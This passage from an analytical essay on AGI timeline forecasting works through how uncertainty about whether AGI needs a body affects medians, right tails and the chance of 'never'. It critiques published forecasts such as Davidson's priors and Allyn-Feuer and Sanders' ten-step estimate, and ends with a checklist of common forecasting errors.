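The 90th percentile depends most on the delay, which moves it by twenty years, compared with sixteen for the body-not-needed median and thirteen for the credence. So how much an input matters depends on which part of the distribution someone uses. Cotra found the same. Raising the amount that companies would initially spend on a training run from $1 billion to $100 billion increased her five-year chance from 3% to 10%, but changed little later on, because spending reached the same ceiling.

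The last two rows of the table may understate the effect of the body-not-needed date, because they leave the body-needed median at 20 years. If AI research goes faster than expected, physical learning may go faster too. Suppose both medians fall in the same proportion, from 8 to 5 years and from 20 to 12.5. Every percentile of the mixture then falls in that proportion, and the 90th drops from 34 years to 21, not to 27. General progress in AI affects both cases, just as the growth of effective compute affected every anchor. Inputs that affect every case deserve the most careful estimates, and they are easy to neglect when the argument is about whether AGI needs a body.

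Uncertainty about the credence needs no special treatment. If the forecaster thinks 10%, 25% and 40% are equally reasonable, averaging the three mixtures gives exactly the mixture for 25%, because the formula only multiplies p by fixed quantities. Uncertainty about the medians does change the distribution. If she is equally unsure whether the body-not-needed median is 5, 8 or 12 years, averaging those three mixtures raises the chance within five years from 25% to 27% and moves the 90th percentile from 34 to 35 years, so the distribution widens at both ends. The change is small here because a log standard deviation of 0.9 already allows for a good deal of uncertainty. It would be much larger with a narrow distribution around a single best guess, as in Hobbhahn's complaint.

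She can also use the tests to decide what to research further. Suppose she runs a small charity and will change its plans if AGI has at least a 20% chance of arriving within five years. With her other inputs fixed, the chance stays at or above 20% unless her credence that AGI needs a body exceeds 42%, which is outside her range of 10–40%, so she can stop reading about embodiment. But if her median arrival time for AGI that doesn't need a body were 12 years instead of 8, the chance would fall to 14% and reverse her decision, so she should spend her time on that estimate. The literature on embodiment is worth reading for someone choosing investments for a pension due in thirty years, because the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by then depends heavily on the credence and the delay.

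## The right tail and the chance of never

The right tail includes the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived thirty years from now. In the running example, that chance is 7% if the forecaster is sure that AGI doesn't need a body, and 12% if she gives a credence of 20% to the claim that it does.

Her distribution is already skewed to the right. AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 2.8 years, a 50% chance within 9.5 and a 90% chance within 34, so the 10th percentile is about 7 years before the median and the 90th is more than 24 years after it. Nothing can arrive before today, so a breakthrough can bring AGI forward by at most 9.5 years from the median, while an obstacle can delay it by fifty. Uncertainty about speed is also usually multiplicative. If eight years of work goes twice as fast as expected, AGI comes four years early, and if it goes half as fast, eight years late. AGI also needs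 all of its parts, so a single late one can delay it.

The necessity claim can only make AGI later, so it stretches the right side further while moving the median only a little.

### Why the average date misleads

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how a long right tail can pull the mean above the median. They asked for the year by which machines able to do most human professions would be 50% likely to exist. Among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092, with a standard deviation of 166 years. For 90% likelihood, the group's median was 2080 and its mean was 2247.

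Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so early answers could not balance a few very late ones. If one of the group's 43 members had answered 3000 instead of 2048, the mean would have risen by 22 years, which is half the gap between the mean and the median. The median would hardly have moved.

The mean of one person's distribution behaves in the same way as those averages over people. The running example has a mean of 15.6 years and gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives sooner than that. The mean is the right number for a few purposes, such as estimating the total cost of an institute that will spend the same sum every year until AGI exists. But someone who takes it to mean that AGI will probably arrive around then will expect AGI too late.

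### What "never" does to a forecast

Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite, so the forecaster should state that chance separately and go on using percentiles.

Suppose she gives "never" a 3% chance if AGI doesn't need a body and 10% if it does. With her 20% credence that it does, her overall chance of "never" is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10%, or 4.4%. The median moves from 9.5 to 9.9 years, but the 90th percentile moves from 34 to 44. If her overall chance of "never" went above 10%, she would have no 90th percentile, because there would be no date by which she gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving.

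Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers in their survey out of their averages. Of the 170 respondents, 7 ticked "never" for the year by which they would give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 28 did for the 90% year. Those 28 saw more than a 10% chance that nobody would ever build it, but they may still have thought it possible. Ranking them after everyone who named a year would have made the median for the 90% year later than the reported 2075.

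The share of people who say "never" depends a good deal on the question. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The other survey asked about an easier target, doing most professions as well as a typical person, and it also had different respondents.

"Never" can also mean several things. AGI might be impossible, people might ban it or lose interest, or a catastrophe might end the research. Forecasters often exclude some of these by assumption. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a forecaster who uses their dates has to add the chance of a disruption. If AGI needs a body, impossibility is the least likely reason for "never", since people show that a creature with a body can become generally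 intelligent. More likely reasons are that nobody managed to reproduce the process in a machine, or that nobody paid for it.

### How wide current forecasts are

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives his own distribution beside Kokotajlo's. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. The table shows both forecasts as of March 2026, in years from that date, with the running example for comparison.

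| Forecast | 10% chance within | Median | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 years | 12 years (2038) | 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | 1 year | 4 years (2030) | 25 years |
| Running example | 2.8 years | 9.5 years | 34 years |

Ord's 90th percentile is 88 years after his median, and his 10th percentile is only 9 years before it. He still gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He advises hedging against early dates while also taking on some projects that need five years or more to produce results.

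Both forecasts have a longer right tail than a lognormal, the shape used in the running example. Ord's median is four times his 10th percentile, so a lognormal would put his 90th percentile at four times his median, or 48 years, but he puts it at 100. Kokotajlo's would be 16 years, but he puts it at 25. The running example therefore slightly underweights late dates, even before the forecaster adds a chance of "never".

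Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier. In April, he and his colleague Eli Lifland brought forward their medians for AI at the level of top experts by about a year and a half (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now infer, so forecasts can also give too little probability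 to early arrival.

Others disagree about how far to move. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a plan that fails if AGI takes longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter research tasks in practice than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

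This dispute is mainly about the next few years. A forecaster who gives 50% to dates before 2028 still has to divide the other 50% between later dates and never, and her reasons for expecting fast progress are little help in estimating how long AGI would take if that progress failed to produce it.

### A tail for when little is known

Forecasters can shape the late part of a distribution by asking how long ambitious projects take when nobody knows how hard they are. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson did this for AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He treated each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success.

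The simplest version is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that, before any attempts, every possible value of the yearly chance of success is equally likely, so the chance of success in the first year is 50%. After n years of failure, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). The rule's early estimates are absurd for AI, since they imply that researchers in 1956 should have been 91% sure of success within ten years.

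Davidson therefore made the first year's chance an input. He chose 1/300 as his central value, after looking at how often ambitious research programmes and transformative technologies had succeeded. If the first year's chance is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how strongly each failure counts. A higher v means that the forecaster was surer of her first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example. A yearly chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly used 1.

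| Chance in the first year | Chance per year after 64 failures (1956–2020) | Chance of success in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The yearly chance falls because each failure is evidence that the problem is one of the harder ones. Someone who always expected the problem to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success, so the lower rows hardly change.

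Davidson also ran the calculation with attempts measured by research effort and by computing power, both of which were growing fast. Combining these, he put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These are poor forecasts to use in 2026 because he deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI had come to AGI, which he listed as a weakness of the method. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term chances too high, because AI was then so far from AGI, but today it makes them look much too low.

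The method is more useful for a part of the forecast where there is still no progress to measure. Suppose AGI needs some way of learning from physical action that nobody has yet thought of. The forecaster might give researchers a 1/30 chance of finding it in the first year. With v equal to 1, the chance that they still haven't found it after n years is 29/(29 + n). The chance that they have found it reaches 50% after 29 years and 90% after 261 years. If she knew that the yearly chance was constant, and it gave the same median, the 90th percentile would be 96 years. The other 165 years come from not knowing how hard the problem is.

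This distribution has no finite mean either, even though researchers are certain to succeed eventually. For long waits, doubling the time only halves the chance that they are still searching. Each doubling adds about the same amount to the average, so the average grows without limit.

Davidson allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave it a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate. Each year without AGI raises that weight, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely if it isn't. After 64 years of failure, a starting weight of 20% rises to 23% if the first-year chance of success, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, and to 67% if it was 1/10. Someone who expected quick success and doesn't revise their estimate of the difficulty therefore ends up believing that AGI is probably impossible. Davidson thought such a large shift implausible, and took it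 as a reason to avoid high first-year chances.

### Counting the same doubt twice

If a published forecast already allows for the necessity claim, using it as the body-not-needed case counts the claim twice.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes the 25% after 2045 to the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong about everything, and to some deference to smart people who expect slow progress. He would be fundamentally wrong if, for example, such AI needed physical learning.

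Suppose that his 25% fully allows for the necessity claim, at the forecaster's own credence of 20%. If AGI needs a body, she gives it about a 50% chance of arriving after 2045, so that case accounts for 20% × 50%, or 10 of his 25 points. The other 15 points come from the 80% of cases in which AGI doesn't need a body, so the chance of a date after 2045 in those cases is 15/80, or about 19%. If she used his 25% there instead, her combined chance of AGI after 2045 would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50%, or 30%, which is five points too high.

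The same subtraction can show that a published forecast doesn't fit her inputs. Kokotajlo's March forecast put only 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Her body-needed case puts 40% there, so at 20% credence it takes up 8 of his 10 points and leaves only 2 for every other reason AGI might be late. He presumably gives the claim much less than 20%, or expects a much shorter delay. If so, his forecast is already close to a body-not-needed forecast, and she can use it as one with little correction.

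If nobody has explained where a forecast's right tail comes from, a forecaster can ask how she would change it if she learned for certain that AGI needs no body. If she wouldn't change it, the tail comes only from other obstacles.

The delay can also introduce double counting. Her earlier table of delays gave 10% to waits of more than thirty years, partly for obstacles that nobody has thought of. That table should include only obstacles to physical learning. Alexander mentions that a shortage of computing power around 2028, or a failure to get AI to learn continuously, might hold up progress. Either would affect AGI whether or not it needs a body, so it belongs in the time for everything else.

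### Several necessity claims at once

The best argument for late dates holds even if each necessity claim is improbable, because it can still be likely that at least one is true. People have proposed many things that AGI might need and current systems lack, including a body, learning that continues after training, explicit symbolic reasoning, drives of its own, and far more computing power than anyone can soon supply. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these five a 20% chance of being necessary. If the five are independent, the chance that AGI needs none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that it needs at least one.

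She may also have set her inputs wrongly. Even if AGI doesn't need a body, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four claims is true. If she arrived at her median of 8 years by assuming that nothing was missing, it is too early.

The 67% depends mostly on assuming that the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her credence in the others. But most of these claims are true only if larger models, trained on more text, video and simulation, can't make up for the missing ingredient. Astral Codex Ten observes that the people who still expect AGI to be far off are mostly those who think the current approach to AI will fail. Such a failure would be a common cause of all five.

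Suppose there is a 50% chance that the current approach is enough, in which case all five claims are false. Otherwise each independently has a 40% chance of being true. Her credence in each is still 20%, but the chance that at least one is true falls to 46%. If the claims were either all true or all false, that chance would be 20%. Dependence can also raise it. If the five were rival diagnoses, of which at most one could be right, their chances would add up to 100%, and she would have to be certain that something was missing.

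Davidson ran into the same difficulty when he modelled AGI as a set of separate requirements. If the requirements are independent, quick success with two of them is no evidence about whether the third will be easy. He called this fairly unrealistic, though he thought the assumption only needed to hold roughly for two of them. Keeping the chance of AGI within a century of 1956 fixed, he found that more requirements slightly raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one requirement to 6.9% with a hundred. This is because many requirements make success very unlikely in the first decades of research, which have already passed. But he assumed only that at least one requirement was unmet in 2020. The argument from five claims is about ingredients that may all still be missing, and the more of those there are, the later AGI will arrive.

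A claim can be true without causing a long delay. If different teams work on all the missing ingredients at once, the delays overlap, and the overall delay is the longest of them. The next table assumes that each claim, if true, has the same spread of delays that was estimated earlier for the body, and that the lengths of the delays are independent.

| Chance of a delay longer than | Body claim alone | Five independent claims | Five claims, 50% chance that the current approach is enough | Five claims, all true or all false |
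|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 56% | 42% | 20% |
| 5 years | 10% | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 15 years | 5% | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| 30 years | 2% | 10% | 9% | 8% |

Whether the claims are true or false together matters a lot for short delays and very little for delays of more than thirty years, so the argument supports a thick right tail more firmly than a late median. Even the 8–10% in the bottom row assumes the waits themselves are independent. But the same money, researchers and computing power would go into all five problems, so some of the waits would probably be long or short together, and the longest would usually be shorter than the table implies.

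Whoever makes the list also chooses how many claims it contains. With ten independent claims at 20%, the chance that at least one is true is 89%, and with twenty it is 99%, even though a longer list adds no evidence about AI. The forecaster can run the calculation backwards to check her credences. If, all things considered, she is 60% confident that nothing is missing, then five independent claims can have a probability of only about 10% each. If she also gives each claim 20%, she has to change one of the two numbers or drop the assumption that the claims are independent.

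## Mistakes that make the forecast too late or too early

A partial belief that AGI needs a body should lengthen the right tail of a forecast and move its median slightly later. Forecasters can easily shift the whole forecast instead, by treating a long delay as certain when the claim is only plausible.

### How 9.5 years becomes 20

In the running example, the forecaster gives 20% credence to the claim that AGI needs a body, and her median forecast for AGI is 9.5 years. She could still end up writing "AGI is 20 years away" without changing any of her beliefs, if she made four simplifications.

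The forecaster first treats her 20% credence that AGI needs a body as a certainty. She writes "AGI may need a body" in one paragraph and "AGI needs a body" in the next, dropping the 80% chance that it doesn't. Her forecast then includes only the case where AGI needs a body, which has a median of 20 years.

Then she replaces a range of delays with one number. The medians of the two cases are 12 years apart, so she adds 12 years to every date in the body-not-needed case. The median stays at 20 years, but AGI now has no chance of arriving in the first 12, whereas in her original body-needed case it had a 22% chance of arriving within ten. The 90th percentile also falls from 63 years to 37, so the fixed delay makes her overconfident at both ends.

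The 12 years may themselves come from adding up the durations of tasks that overlap. Physical learning that takes 12 years delays AGI by 12 years only if it starts after everything else is ready.

A forecaster may assume that robotics will keep advancing at today's pace. A robot fleet that would take decades to collect enough data at its present size might take six years if it doubled every year, so an estimate of 12 years for physical learning may assume little or no growth.

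| Forecast | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI arrives in 20 years" | 0% | 0% | 20 years | 20 years |
| Certain that AGI needs a body, fixed 12-year delay | 0% | 0% | 20 years | 37 years |
| Certain that AGI needs a body, range of delays | 6% | 22% | 20 years | 63 years |
| 20% credence, fixed 12-year delay | 24% | 48% | 10.7 years | 29 years |
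| 20% credence, range of delays | 25% | 52% | 9.5 years | 34 years |
| The same, with a body-needed median of 13 years | 27% | 56% | 8.8 years | 29 years |

The last row uses the earliest median that the earlier table of delays supported.

Most of the error in the median comes from leaving out the 20% credence. Restoring it moves the median from 20 years to about 11, and correcting the delay then moves it by less than two more years. A forecaster with time to check only one thing should check that her calculation includes her credence.

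### When a late date is right

A median of 20 years isn't always a mistake, but it usually requires a very high credence in the necessity claim. If a forecaster's median is 8 years when AGI doesn't need a body and 20 years when it does, a credence of 67% gives a combined median of 15 years, and only certainty gives 20. If she thought that needing a body would delay AGI almost for ever, a credence of 41% would be enough. That is just above her range of 10–40%, and few people have evidence for a delay that long.

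Good evidence for a long delay mostly affects the late dates in a forecast. If a forecaster gives 20% credence to the claim that AGI needs a body, and her median is 40 years if the claim is true, she could fairly write that AGI has a one-in-ten chance of taking 49 years or more. She couldn't write that AGI is 40 years away, because her combined median would still be about 10 years. The evidence also has to concern something that more money and more robots can't speed up. An impression that robots are clumsy isn't enough, because it doesn't support any particular number.

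A forecast can also give a late date because of how it defines AGI. If the definition includes physical work, AGI requires robots, and they may well be the last part to be ready.

A forecast may also be late for reasons unrelated to bodies. Erdil's median for automating remote work was about 20 years, and someone who agrees with him can forecast late AGI while giving no weight to the claim that AGI needs a body. She should then explain her date with his reasons, not the need for a body, because persuading her that AGI needs no body wouldn't change her date.

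### Statements that sound like the error

A forecaster can mistake one way of doing something for the only way, and leave no probability for ways they haven't thought of. A 1920 New York Times editorial made this mistake when it declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. The editorial was right that a rocket must push against something, but wrong that this had to be outside the rocket. A rocket pushes against the propellant it throws out. The newspaper retracted the editorial in 1969, with astronauts on their way to the Moon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) cites the editorial as a warning to forecasters.

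Goldberg said that a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at the current rate of data collection. Quoting that figure as a forecast is a mistake because it assumes the rate won't change. He was measuring a gap and went on to propose a way of closing it. Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis that general intelligence needs embodiment includes no date. A reader who adds that good robots are decades away has supplied the date herself, and has probably also treated the hypothesis as established.

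Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, write, "We think robot bodies will be needed for transformative AGI." By transformative AGI they mean AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including manual jobs, so the robots are needed to do the work, not for the AI to learn from. Without that definition, the sentence looks like the claim that AGI needs a body to learn.

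"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" comes closer to the error when it discusses training. It says that if AI has to learn skilled work as people do, by trying things in sequence for 20 to 30 years, the algorithms and hardware could be ready by 2043 but the AI "chemists and lawyers" would not appear until 2073. That turns a range of delays into one number. It also puts all the training after everything else, because the paper expects that affordable hardware for a system on the scale of a human brain would not exist until shortly before 2043. But the paper gives a 40% chance that someone finds a faster way to train AI in time.

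### Ten steps to 0.4%

The 40% is one of ten probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply together. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems cost at most $25 an hour, including the robot, and are already in use on a large scale.

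They then listed what has to happen first. Each probability in the table assumes the steps above it succeed. The right-hand column gives their rougher estimates for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
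| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't cause a long delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't cause a long delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't cause a long delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause a long delay | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

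Their case for including robots is economic. About 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour, so AI that costs that much and has no body would replace only a small minority of jobs. With a budget of $10 an hour for the body, a robot that lasts 20,000 hours can cost up to $200,000, and they found estimates above and below that price. They were more worried about scale, because doing a tenth of the world's work, with robots needed for most of it, would take about 40 million new robots a year. Tesla had needed 13 years to go from its first car to making a million cars a year.

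Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of roughly 50,000 a year. Reaching 40 million a year takes nearly ten doublings. If shipments double every year, that happens around 2036. If they double every two years, it happens around 2045, which is too late for a 2043 forecast. So a probability of 60% by 2043 is not obviously too low or too high, especially as most of today's humanoids can't do the jobs in question.

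The learning step has more to do with the claim that AGI needs a body. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask readers to imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, with films, sounds and tastes but no chance to act, and then expecting the adult to go off to college. People learn by acting and seeing what happens. An AI cook that has to learn from each soufflé before baking the next can't get through a hundred any faster than a human cook can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see three possible ways around this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool the results. One of these, or something else, would have to work very well by 2043. They put the chance of that at 40% and say this may be too high.

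"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts a 60% chance on the step of developing cheap, capable robots, and lets readers who think robots are unnecessary enter 100% instead. A reader who is unsure should enter a weighted average of the two. If she gives a 20% chance that transformative AGI needs robots, the right entry is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100%, or 92%. Entering 60% would make her forecast too late, and entering 100% would make it too early.

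Raising the probability for robots to 92% only increases the product from 0.4% to 0.6%, and raising it to 100% gives 0.7%. Setting the learning step to 100% instead gives 1.0%, and setting both to 100% gives 1.7%. The 16% for running costs reduces the product by far the most. It is based on an estimate that AI doing as much computation as a human brain would have cost about a million dollars an hour on 2023 hardware. The 0.4% is therefore not evidence that AGI has to wait for robots.

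It also matters which event is being forecast. The first public demonstration of AI that can do desk work doesn't require large numbers of robots, or enough chips to do a tenth of the world's labour. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" itself says that AGI too expensive or too uneven to transform the economy may well arrive by 2043.

### Is the chain a trick?

Critics accused the paper of the multiple-stage fallacy, which is splitting an outcome into so many stages that the product of their probabilities has to be small. Ten stages with a 90% chance each multiply to only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves give a well-known example. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is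 stronger than those odds suggest, so his chance at the sixth should be above 50%.

Some critics were wrong to say that probabilities can be multiplied only when the events are independent. The chance that A and B both happen is always P(A) × P(B | A), and "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" describes its estimates as conditional in this way. Its product is too small only if some of the later steps were estimated without fully imagining that the earlier ones had succeeded. A reader who suspects this can follow the paper's own advice for steps that succeed or fail together, which is to keep the least likely and set the others to 100%. Doing that for all five technical steps raises the result from 0.4% to 6%.

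The paper gives two defenses of its numbers. The first is that they are already adjusted for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world but would also run a higher risk of war and regulation. The second is that the same method gives 41% for 2100, so it can produce a large number. That is true, but it doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 are properly conditional, and at least one of them looks as if it isn't. The paper takes one technology-slowing depression in 200 years as the historical rate, which gives a 10% chance in 20 years. It uses the same 10% for a world on its way to transformative AGI, although an enormous boom in AI ought to change the odds one way or the other. That step hardly affects the final probability. But Sanders, replying to critics, conceded that the 70% chance of avoiding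 derailment by war might depend too much on today's concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, when an earlier step has chip production expanding everywhere.

Another objection was that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. One critic proposed adding a race between countries, breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and a boom in investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting AGI back on course for 2043, the total rises to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give a much higher estimate. But 5% is generous, because if the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of all succeeding, most failures would probably be by a wide margin, and one such event would rarely make up the difference. At 1% each, the total is about 3%.

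Even 3% is about eight times the published figure of 0.4%, which is a reason to distrust that figure. Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments changes a probability of 25% only slightly, but it can greatly change one as small as 0.4%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list is wrong in some important way, and that transformative AGI would then have a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, and 2 percentage points of that come from the possibility that the list is wrong.

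### Is learning time a real obstacle?

Critics also doubted the learning step. People acquire most physical skills within ten years, and an adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours by drawing on what she already knows. AI developers can also run tens of thousands of copies of a system at once. One critic estimated that existing trial-and-error methods need about 10,000 sequential rounds, with most of the practice happening in parallel within each round. For a task that takes an hour, the rounds would take a little over a year.

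Sanders agreed that learning time would be no obstacle if AGI existed today, and said it becomes one only if AGI arrives late. If it arrived in 2038, developers would have about four years to train it for nearly every job. But he thought contact with the real world would be the bottleneck even with thousands of copies of the AGI. The game-playing program AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and determine the winner at once. Self-driving cars have neither advantage, so companies had to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. Sanders added that firms very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however intelligent.

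Since then, evidence from robotics has favoured the critics on manual skills. After training on recordings of people, one of the three workarounds the paper listed, Generalist AI's model needed about an hour of robot data for each simple task. We can infer little from this result about skills like running a company, where the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

The larger problem with the learning step is that its chance of finishing by 2043 depends on when it starts. A ten-year training period still allows AGI by 2043 if the algorithms and hardware are ready in 2030, but not if they are ready in 2038. A single 40% probability for the step leaves this out. A forecaster can instead add a range of training delays to each possible date for everything else to be ready, then calculate the chance of AGI by 2043 or any other year.

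Critics also argued that very capable AI could manage with clumsy robots or pay people to do the physical work. Sanders answered that existing robots can't be good enough for most jobs, because plenty of people would operate them remotely for a dollar an hour and hardly anyone hires them to do it. He also thought it would be odd to call all work automated if an AI were the boss and everyone else still went to work. He is right about that if the forecast is for the automation of all work. If the forecast is only for desk work, an AI could hire people for physical tasks and still meet the target, just as Ma and Narayanan's imagined internet agent keeps a human helper.

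### Errors in the other direction

A forecaster who gives the claim that AGI needs a body a 10% or 20% chance may decide that this is small enough to ignore. If she looks only at the median, this will seem harmless, because rounding 20% down to zero only moves it from 9.5 to 8 years. But she will then report a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 25 years, when her own beliefs imply 16%. Ignoring several such claims makes the error larger. If she drops five independent claims about what AGI needs, each with a 10% chance of being true, she ignores a 41% chance that at least one is true.

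Quoting only the median can hide an even bigger difference. Suppose one forecaster uses a single lognormal distribution with a median of 10.7 years and the same spread as in the running example. Her 90th percentile is 34 years. Another gives 20% probability to the case where AGI needs a body, with a median of 2,000 years, and otherwise uses the running example. His median is also 10.7 years, but his 90th percentile is about 2,000 years. If both write "AGI in about eleven years", readers can't tell how much they disagree about the chance of later dates.

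The remaining mistake is to treat success on mental tasks as proof that AGI needs no body, however AGI is defined. A language model that passes law exams shows that they don't require a body. If AGI means doing the desk work of nearly every occupation, such results are evidence against the claim that AGI needs a body, though only a system that did all that work would refute it. If AGI must also do manual work, passing exams can't show that it needs no robot.

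Even in desk work, doing one part of a job well is different from doing the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that by 2023 radiologists were regularly using AI tools and American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists and job advertisements were increasing. Kevin Fischer, who had taken one of the first such products through approval, explained that radiologists picture the brain in three dimensions, can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and spend much of their time talking to other doctors. Recognising patterns in images was only part of the work. Plumbing also requires manual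 skill, which radiology mostly doesn't, so the step from benchmark results to doing a plumber's job is longer still.

### Checking a written forecast

Most of these mistakes leave traces in the wording. The quotations in the table are invented.

| Mistake | How it shows in a written forecast | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Credence becomes certainty | "AGI may need a body, so it is decades away" | State the credence, and give the other case its own dates |
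| One number for the delay | "Robots will add 12 years" | Give a range, with some probability on almost no delay |
| Adding up work that overlaps | "Eight years for software, then 12 for robots" | Ask which work can start now, and count only the extra wait |
| Freezing the pace of robotics | "At the current rate" | Recalculate with growth, and say how long it would have to last |
| Switching targets | An argument about desk work that cites how badly robots do housework | Name the tasks AGI has to do, and keep to them |
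| A chain of steps that are not fully conditional | Many probabilities multiplied to give a tiny one | Re-estimate each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and add a chance that the list is wrong |
| Rounding a small credence to zero | "Most experts doubt this, so we ignore it" | Keep the 10% or 20%, and check the 90th percentile |
| Quoting only the median | "AGI in about ten years" | Add the 10th and 90th percentiles and the chance of "never" |
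| Mental success as proof for every target | "It passes the exams, so AGI doesn't need a body" | Say which tasks the result covers, and which the target adds |

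## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives and time passes

News can change a forecaster's credence that AGI needs a body, her expected arrival date if it doesn't, or her expected arrival date if it does. A single median combines all three, which is one reason changes in the Metaculus medians are hard to interpret. She has to decide which input the news affects before she decides how far to revise her forecast.

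### Three pieces of news

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

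Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores comes from Epoch AI correcting errors in the test's problems in June 2026. The technology firm Digital Applied (2026) notes that every system's score went up afterwards, probably because the old errors had penalised right answers. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. That access probably doesn't explain much of the rise, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though that difference could be chance.

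Even after those discounts, AI reasoning improved much faster than most people expected, so the forecaster should move her body-not-needed dates earlier. If she cuts the median of those dates from 8 years to 6 and changes nothing else, her combined median falls from 9.5 years to 7.4. She has reasons not to go below 6. Mathematics is a small part of desk work, and AI systems did poorly on at least one harder mathematics test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

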